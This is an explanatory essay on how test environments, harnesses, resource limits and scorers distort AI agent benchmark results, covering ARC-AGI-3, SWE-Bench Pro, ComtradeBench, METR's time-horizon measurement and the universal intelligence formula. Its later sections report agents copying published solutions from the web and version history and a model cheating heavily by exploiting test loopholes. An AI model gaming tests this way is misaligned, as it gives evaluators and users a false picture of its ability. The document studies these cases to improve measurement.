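*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, attributed the models' failures to the test. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write down, so a full answer for the 15-disk tower needs about 330,000 tokens, and the models could produce only 64,000 to 100,000. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the grader counted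 every such case as a failure. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

Lawsen was right about the largest puzzles. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. But the length limit can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens to write. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

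The recorded moves are evidence against early stopping as the full explanation. If a model had only stopped early, its list of moves would be correct but incomplete. Shojaee and colleagues found instead that the models typically made an illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves. The short programs show that the models knew the method, which is common in textbooks and online, but not that they could carry out every step themselves.

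The models may simply have made occasional slips. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve a 5-disk tower in 86% of attempts, an 8-disk tower in 28% and a 10-disk tower in less than 1%, so accuracy can fall steeply without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. But with a constant rate of slips, the first mistake should come at about the same point however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves before its first mistake with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12, so something about the larger puzzle seems to have made it less accurate.

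Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated two of the puzzles with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that the model never had to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at around 8 disks. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model solved some with 100 pairs. Those puzzles need hardly any planning because the boat holds four. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

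So the test's faults explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not the failures at 8 disks, at least for these models, all from 2025 or earlier. Researchers still use River Crossing, for instance in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), because a single unsafe crossing invalidates the whole solution.

### How to find a binding constraint

The basic method is to relax a limit until the score stops changing, but evaluators can stop too soon. In Anthropic's experiment, an evaluator who stopped after tripling the memory would have concluded that memory didn't matter.

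Relaxing one limit at a time can also mislead. An agent might score 40% and still score 40% with more memory, because the larger programs it can now run don't finish in time. More time alone might not raise the score either, because those programs still run out of memory. With more of both, the agent might score 55%. Starting with generous limits on everything and then tightening them one by one is safer.

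Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with far more resources than the agents were likely to need, then choosing settings that left the results unchanged. Every task had the same 8-hour time limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum reply length. Terminal-Bench notes that a setting for longer replies, which the maintainers hadn't switched on, might have helped.

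Its maintainers also have to run everything again if they change the memory or the time limit, because the agents might have worked differently from the start. If they only correct a grader, they can apply it to the answers they already have.

Evaluators need repeat runs to show whether a limit mattered, and the record of each run to help explain why. From the record alone, they would have attributed 5.8% of the results in Anthropic's strictest setting to the container, although most of those agents would have failed anyway. A higher score alone doesn't show what the agent did with the extra resources.

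Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of records from well-known benchmarks. They cite findings that tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests, and that a scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was on a set of METR's tasks. In their own study of a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline customers, they found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the main measure by nearly 50%. That measure is how often an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task.

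They advise evaluators to decide what they want to learn before reading. An evaluator looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, needs to avoid missing cases and can check each suspected one by hand. An evaluator estimating how often a memory limit caused failures also needs to avoid counting crashes that made no difference.

### Is doing well with little an ability?

A generous test may hide a real skill. The models that solved bn-fit-modify without installing anything had found a better solution for a small computer, so it seems unfair to call the memory limit a fault in the test. Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate to test both whether an agent can write lean code and whether it can make good use of plentiful resources.

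Solving a problem with few resources is a different ability from solving it at all, and a single score under a tight limit mixes the two. An agent that fails might be using resources inefficiently, or it might not know how to fit a Bayesian network. A tight limit is also a poor test of efficiency if the agent doesn't know about it. An agent might avoid the large software packages if the instructions stated how much memory it had.

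Evaluators can often measure both abilities by setting generous limits and recording what the agent uses. They can then work out from one long run whether the agent would have finished within any smaller token budget, as McFadyen and colleagues did to draw their curves. This may underestimate what the agent can do on small budgets, because an agent that knew it had few tokens might have used them more carefully.

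Irregular suggests another measure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that hardly any attempt succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra money goes on attempts that were never going to work. A company can choose the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. Somebody worried about misuse should look at larger budgets, because a wealthy attacker may pay more for each success.

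A test with generous limits can still show waste if it reports how many tokens each agent used. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a buyer can compare their token use as well as their scores.

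## Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

A harness can limit an agent's performance by discarding what the agent has learned, even when the agent has plenty of time and tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra played the same 55 puzzle games in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier thinking the model could still use.

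### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the benchmark's games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and may also be able to click on a cell. Nobody explains what these do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

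The score depends on how many moves the agent makes. If people typically finish a level in *h* moves and the agent takes *a* moves, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

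The score therefore differs from the share of games an agent can finish. An agent that plays the first three levels of a five-level game as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 40% on that game. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%.

The foundation asked ten members of the public to try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. It published 25 games as a demonstration, tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55, and keeps another 55 for a competition.

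### What the official harness discarded

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark, although it had finished much longer commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and ideas behind them. Suppose it presses a key, sees a block turn, and works out that the block must face a gap before a door will open. On its next turn it can see that the block turned, but it has lost the idea about the door unless it wrote it in its reply. If it didn't, it has to work out the rule again and may reach a different conclusion. Because the player has to discover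 the game's rules, the model loses most of its progress when it loses such ideas.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most about 42 grids fit. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of one public game. A model playing that level could lose the record of its first moves before finishing, along with the earlier levels where it had learned what the controls do.

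OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages, it used *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports that Sol thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, Sol finished all six levels. Because OpenAI made both changes together, the overall gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

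OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. The average can be this low even though people can solve every game, because many testers didn't finish, and the standard for completing a level efficiently comes only from those who completed it.

### Astra's scores by effort and harness

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it under both approaches. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

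| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

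In the Standard harness, Astra's score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In the Provider Adapter, the score hardly changes with effort, and even with no reasoning effort it is 34 points higher than the best Standard result. Effort probably matters more in the Standard harness because it partly makes up for lost memory. Without its earlier reasoning, a model has to reconstruct the rules of the game before each move, and more thinking helps it do so correctly. If the reasoning is kept, the model can do most of this work once. But scores in the Provider Adapter are so close to 100% that extra effort could hardly raise them, so harder games might show a larger effect.

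In the Standard harness, Astra scored almost 18 points higher with reasoning effort set to "none" than to "low", which is odd. The model's instructions, published in *ARC-AGI-3*, state that its entire reply will be carried to the next turn. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have reasoned in its reply, so the reasoning carried over. At low effort, it may have written less in the reply and reasoned a little in private, and the harness discarded the private reasoning. Evaluators could test this hypothesis by comparing the length and content of the replies at the two settings.

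Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance. The difference between the harnesses is much too consistent to be chance, since the Provider Adapter leads by at least 35 points at every level of effort. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter across the cases it solved in both harnesses.

Astra was still much more expensive than human testers, a difference the benchmark's efficiency measure leaves out because it counts only moves. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

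### Which scores can be compared?

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote states that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, but not that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8%.

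| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, because both scores come from the same harness and the same games. Astra still leads by 55 points. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% makes the lead look like 92 points, but 37 of those appear only because the 99.9% was scored on a different harness.

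Sol would probably have scored well above 7.8% on the semi-private games if it had kept its reasoning. Its 38.3% on the public games can't replace the missing semi-private score in the table, because the two sets differ in difficulty. The foundation has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's scores in the Standard harness suggest that the public games are easier.

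Some of Astra's 55-point lead over Sol may come from taking better notes rather than from solving puzzles better. Good notes are an advantage in the Standard harness. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, and recorded one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Note-taking is part of the ability being tested only if the evaluator wants to know how well a model manages its own memory.

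Other comparisons mix different sets of games. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists Nvidia's perfect score as a self-reported result on the public games. The 30.2% is an official score, so the games changed as well as the harness. A perfect score on the public games is also weak evidence of ability by itself, because the foundation released a program that achieves one by replaying recorded human moves.

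The competition uses a third set of conditions. Systems must run offline on a single graphics processor and finish within nine hours. Banwait's own system scored 16.53 there, against 1.21 for the first milestone winner. That is a large improvement under those limits, though still far below Astra's scores.

### A common interface or a familiar one

*ARC-AGI-3* argues for a minimal interface partly because a specialised harness can contain much of its designers' intelligence. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. If the official leaderboard allowed such harnesses, a company could raise its ranking by hiring people to study the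 games.

This is a good argument against harnesses designed for the benchmark, but a weak one against the two settings OpenAI used. The company offers them to any developer and uses them in ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex. They also worked on the semi-private games when the foundation itself ran the test. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, seems to accept this distinction. According to Noqta, he would rule out harnesses built for the benchmark but allow general settings available to every user.

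The foundation's better argument is that comparing models requires testing them under the same conditions. Each developer manages long conversations differently, so a difference between two scores in Provider Adapters may reflect the developers' methods rather than the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the simple interface.

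OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way, so deleting the reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for and that users don't normally encounter. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the argument is sound. An identical harness can also affect models unequally, because a model that does most of its thinking in private loses more when its reasoning is deleted than one that writes its thoughts in its replies.

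The common interface may also have suited some companies' models better than others. The Decoder describes a dispute in July over whether the foundation had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, the low score would be less useful even for comparing Sol with Claude.

The Standard harness measures how well a model performs when it can keep only what it writes down. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a developer who will use Astra with its normal memory features. Neither score is a general measure of Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games.

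The foundation now reports both scores. In April 2026 it had planned to put harness-driven results on a separate community leaderboard and not normally verify them. By September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explained both harnesses, and the testing policy in force in late November still requires separate, clearly labelled results. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the successor's launch to 17 November, and GPT-6 Astra's scores don't automatically apply to the new model.

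### Which harness is closer to the human test?

ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems exactly the same test. Its human testers came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and got no instructions for the individual games. They had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

In that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test, because no tester had to begin each move with only a list of earlier moves and whatever she had said aloud. The match isn't exact, since a model can keep a word-for-word record of its recent reasoning, while people forget details. But the Standard harness doesn't match the human test either, because it lets the model keep written notes. The instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* also don't warn the model that its private reasoning will disappear. A person who knew she would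 forget everything she didn't write down would probably take more careful notes.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn games of this kind in fewer moves than a typical person who finishes them. The size of the lead is less certain, because the foundation paid testers for finishing games, not for using few moves, and some may have explored more than they needed to.

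Human testers also saw the games as coloured shapes on a screen, while the models read the grid as text. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, the opening level of one game in several forms. It used 200 to 300 moves and failed when the grid was given as numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 moves with a picture. People need about 10. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference is large enough to justify a proper experiment.

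*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format isn't what limits the models, because Opus 4.6 could solve one game with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model write programs to extract information from its earlier observations, which may have helped it handle the format. Astra's results are better evidence, because if the Provider Adapter gave it the same text grids, then reading text didn't prevent it from scoring 99.9%. Weaker models may still lose points because of the format.

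ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the grid. In other games it built planners and search programs.

The foundation treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Astra deserves credit for the tools, since it worked out the rules and wrote the programs itself. But a computer ran them, and a search program can try thousands of simulated moves without making one that counts towards the score. A human tester who understood the maze equally well would have had to do that search in her head. It would be fairer to compare PRO-LONG with human programmers who had computers.

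## When does an environment make an agent look more able than it is?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. In 1904 a group of experts looked for trickery and found none. Hans often answered correctly even when strangers questioned him without von Osten there.

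The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. In one addition test, two people each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong when nobody did. He also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner, though neither condition would have stopped a horse that could add from adding.

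Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. They didn't know they were doing it. Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they straightened up. Pfungst could set him tapping by leaning forward without asking anything.

Hans's real ability was therefore to notice movements so small that the experts had missed them, while the questioners did the arithmetic. The experts had ruled out fraud, but not help from people who didn't know they were giving it.

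A success is normally stronger evidence about ability than a failure is, but only if the environment didn't produce it. An environment can inflate a score by supplying the answer, as Hans's questioners did. It can also do the hard part of the task, or use a scoring method that an agent can satisfy without doing the task.

### Answers within reach

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from public software projects whose programmers have already made the required changes, so the solutions are online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, measured how often an agent retrieved these solutions. Cursor ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 731 public tasks at its maximum reasoning effort. A second AI system read the record of each run, without seeing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known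 solution. In 57% of runs the agent had found it on the web, and in 9% it had found it in the project's version history, which was still in the container. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the solution.

Cursor then removed the version history and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the changes didn't favor the company's own product. Because Cursor made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from blocking internet access alone. Some agents may also have lost access to documentation they would have used legitimately.

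An agent that copies an answer may be able to solve the task without it. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copied, they account for about 55 of its 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14. It could apparently solve around three-quarters of the tasks whose solutions it had copied. This estimate is rough because results vary between runs, but a more direct count is similar. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model copied published solutions on 351 tasks it passed, and that it still passed 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

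Some of the 237 may still reflect memory, because the published solutions are older than the models and could have been in their training data. Blocking the internet during a test doesn't prevent a model from recalling solutions it saw in training.

Copying can also change how models compare. Cursor repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark:

| Model | Ordinary harness | History removed, internet restricted |
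|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the ordinary harness but by only 6 under the restrictions. The restrictions also move Composer 2.5 from above Opus 4.6 to below it. Cursor found smaller gaps for OpenAI's models, and it notes that agents tried to find the answers more often when instructed to keep working without stopping. How much scores are inflated therefore depends on the model's tendencies and the prompt, as well as on whether the answer is available.

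A sudden improvement on a single benchmark can be a warning sign. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model the company was training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, without a similar rise on other benchmarks. The model had been finding solutions in the version history.

The instructions can also reveal the answer. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks and classed this as the main problem in 22 of them. One description specified which block of code to change, and the corrected version specifies only how the program should behave.

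Current models also seem able to program without copying. With no internet access, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, many of them after repairs. The repairs make that figure hard to compare with Opus 4.8's 73.0%, but they don't account for the high pass rate.

### A harness that does the hard part

An agent can also pass a test because its harness makes the difficult decisions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in its own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to collect trade records from a simulated online service, which returns them a page at a time, and submit a clean and complete set. The service sometimes fails, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals.

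On the published leaderboard, Claude and another company's model, Kimi, both scored 97.5 out of 100. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing difficult to do.

Zhang and colleagues compared three levels of help:

| Level | What the harness does | What the model does | Result |
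|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everything difficult, including the final submission | Fills in a few details, such as which query to run | Seven models submitted identical records |
| L1 | Goes through the pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after a fault | No model skipped in 120 runs, and each retrieved about 83% of the records |
| L2 | Gives the model the tools | Everything else, including writing out and submitting the records | Eight models' average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 |

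The L2 scores use F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of all correct records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits 80 of the 100 correct records and nothing else has P = 1 and R = 0.8, so it scores 0.89.

The most helpful harness hides differences between models because their scores no longer depend on the decisions that would separate them. At L2, the models also differed in reliability. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged almost the same, 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5 scored close to zero on its worst run, while Haiku never scored below 0.787.

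Giving models a decision to make doesn't always distinguish them. At L1, every model made the same choice. A harness that helps too much can make a model look more able than it is, but L2 gave weak models so little help that it hid an ability they had. Llama 3.3 70B retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but scored zero at L2, where it submitted an empty set. It could fetch records but couldn't manage the extra work of writing them all out.

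Zhang and colleagues propose that a score should count as evidence about a model only if the harness leaves the model every decision the benchmark claims to test. When it doesn't, the evaluator can return the missing decisions to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system. Relabelling would have been reasonable here, because the submitted records were correct in the L0 runs that the researchers checked, so a customer who wanted clean trade data would have got it. Zhang and colleagues describe harnesses like L0 as common, but they compared the three levels on only this one benchmark.

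*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes more levels of help, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. In the main experiment, agents had ten attempts to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. Some agents got only the goal and the tools. Others also got a list of possible strategies or summaries of research papers, but didn't have to use either. The most tightly guided agents had to justify each attempt with evidence or adapt a published method every time.

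With an open instruction, Claude Code mostly adjusted the proportions of examples from different sources, and only 27% of its attempts tried a new kind of strategy. When it had to adapt published methods, 67% did. The best trained model's score rose from 34.0 to 34.9 and the average from 33.7 to 34.0, but each average came from only three sessions, so the improvement is uncertain. Requiring evidence for each attempt lowered the average to 32.9, so more guidance doesn't always raise the score. It does change what a good score means. An agent that succeeds only when told to adapt a published method has shown that it can carry out research steps, which is weaker than showing that it would choose them itself. Testing an agent with different amounts of guidance would show how much direction it needs.

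### Scoring that doesn't require the task

ComtradeBench's original scorer had a separate fault in that it never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with each combination of harness and scorer. Under the L0 harness, even a scorer that checked the records couldn't separate the models, because they had all submitted identical records. Under the L2 harness, the original scorer separated them but gave Llama a score of 0.523 for submissions that were entirely wrong. Correcting only the scorer or only the harness would have left the leaderboard misleading.

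Scorers that check real results can also check too little. Dan and colleagues judged that 34 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks had insufficient tests. In one, the agent had to add a cache, but the tests covered only error cases, so a version that never stored or returned anything would have passed. The researchers also found that a program could get full marks without changing any source code, because the grader ran in the container the agent had just used. They now grade each solution in a fresh container.

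### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

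METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
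| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator excludes the six tasks, and 90% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length would be above the model's time horizon under the first rule and below it under the other two.

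Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The SWE-Bench Pro results make this plausible, since about two-thirds of the copied passes held up without copying, although METR's longest tasks may be different. Leaving out the cheating attempts treats the remaining tasks as representative, which they won't be if the model cheats mainly when stuck. Counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as the programming skill the task was meant to test.

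METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be more informative than choosing between the rules. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating.

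### Is the help legitimate if deployed agents have it too?

Internet access and a helpful harness don't inflate an agent's score when the claim is about a particular product and its users will get the same help. For example, a company that buys the L0 version of the trade-data agent doesn't need to care whether the model or the harness removes the duplicates. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that token limits distort a measurement of general capacity but may be part of what is being measured when the claim is about one model in one harness with one budget.

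When an agent finds a test's answers online, its score usually overstates how well it will work as a product. The deployed agent may have the same internet access, but the solution to a new bug isn't online yet. The horse Clever Hans likewise could give the right answer only when somebody present already knew it. But if a company runs an old version of a public program, it may want the agent to find the published fix and apply it. Jain accepts that broad access can be part of a task, and prefers tests built from private code, where agents can use their normal tools without finding the answer.

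The reply also fails for most claims about the model alone. A developer may say that a new model is better at programming than the last one, but if most of its lead disappears when the answers are out of reach, most of that lead wasn't programming skill. A score in one harness also doesn't show how the model will do in another. *DCAS* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that every fine-tuned model it tested did worse in at least one harness it hadn't been trained in. Customers who use the developer's harness can rely on the developer's score more than customers who build their own.

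Scoring loopholes are the hardest to defend in this way, because a customer who wants working software gains nothing from an agent that only satisfies a faulty test. But someone responsible for security may care more about those runs than about the ones in which the agent followed the rules. An agent that often finds ways around a test's rules has shown an ability that could matter elsewhere, even if the test was meant to measure something else.

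## Can capability be measured without choosing an environment?

If a single environment can make an agent look more or less capable than it is, an evaluator could test the agent in many. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then proposes a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate.

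In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so the tester doesn't have to explain it. Animal researchers use food in the same way, and Legg and Hutter warn that with machines, as with animals, a low score may mean only that the agent never worked out what the task was.

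### Adding up every environment

The formula is Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E contains every environment that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The environments may involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
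- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Complexity in this sense differs from size. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a very short program can print it. Complexity also differs from difficulty, because a complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

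Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, and anyone who answered 58 on an intelligence test would get the question wrong. Similarly, the weights should give a higher score, on average, to agents that favour simple explanations.

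Specialized agents score poorly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would excel in one fairly complex environment and fail in nearly all the others, so its universal intelligence would be very low.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure can be computed only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

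### Changing the weights can change the winner

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A's expected reward is 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game. Agent B's is 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. If the shortest description of the maze takes 1 bit and that of the card game takes 3, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. A then scores 0.4 + 0.025 = 0.425, and B scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

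| | Maze | Card game | Score if the maze is simpler | Score if the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.2 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Swapping the weights puts B well ahead, although neither agent has changed. Which environment is simpler depends partly on the programming language used to describe them. The maze has a very short description in a language with a built-in command for drawing mazes, but not in one made for card games. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs the descriptions the *reference machine*.

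They argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any suitable machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to each environment's complexity, and they expect the program to be short for reasonable machines. But complexity appears in the exponent of the weight, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. The reversal in the table took only 2 bits per environment.

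### An agent that does nothing can come out near the top

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how serious this problem is by describing an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the agent always gets the maximum reward, and another leads to "hell", where it never gets any. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and share the other 0.1% among all the rest. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell, whatever it does afterwards. The weighting still meets the formal requirements, because every environment keeps some weight.

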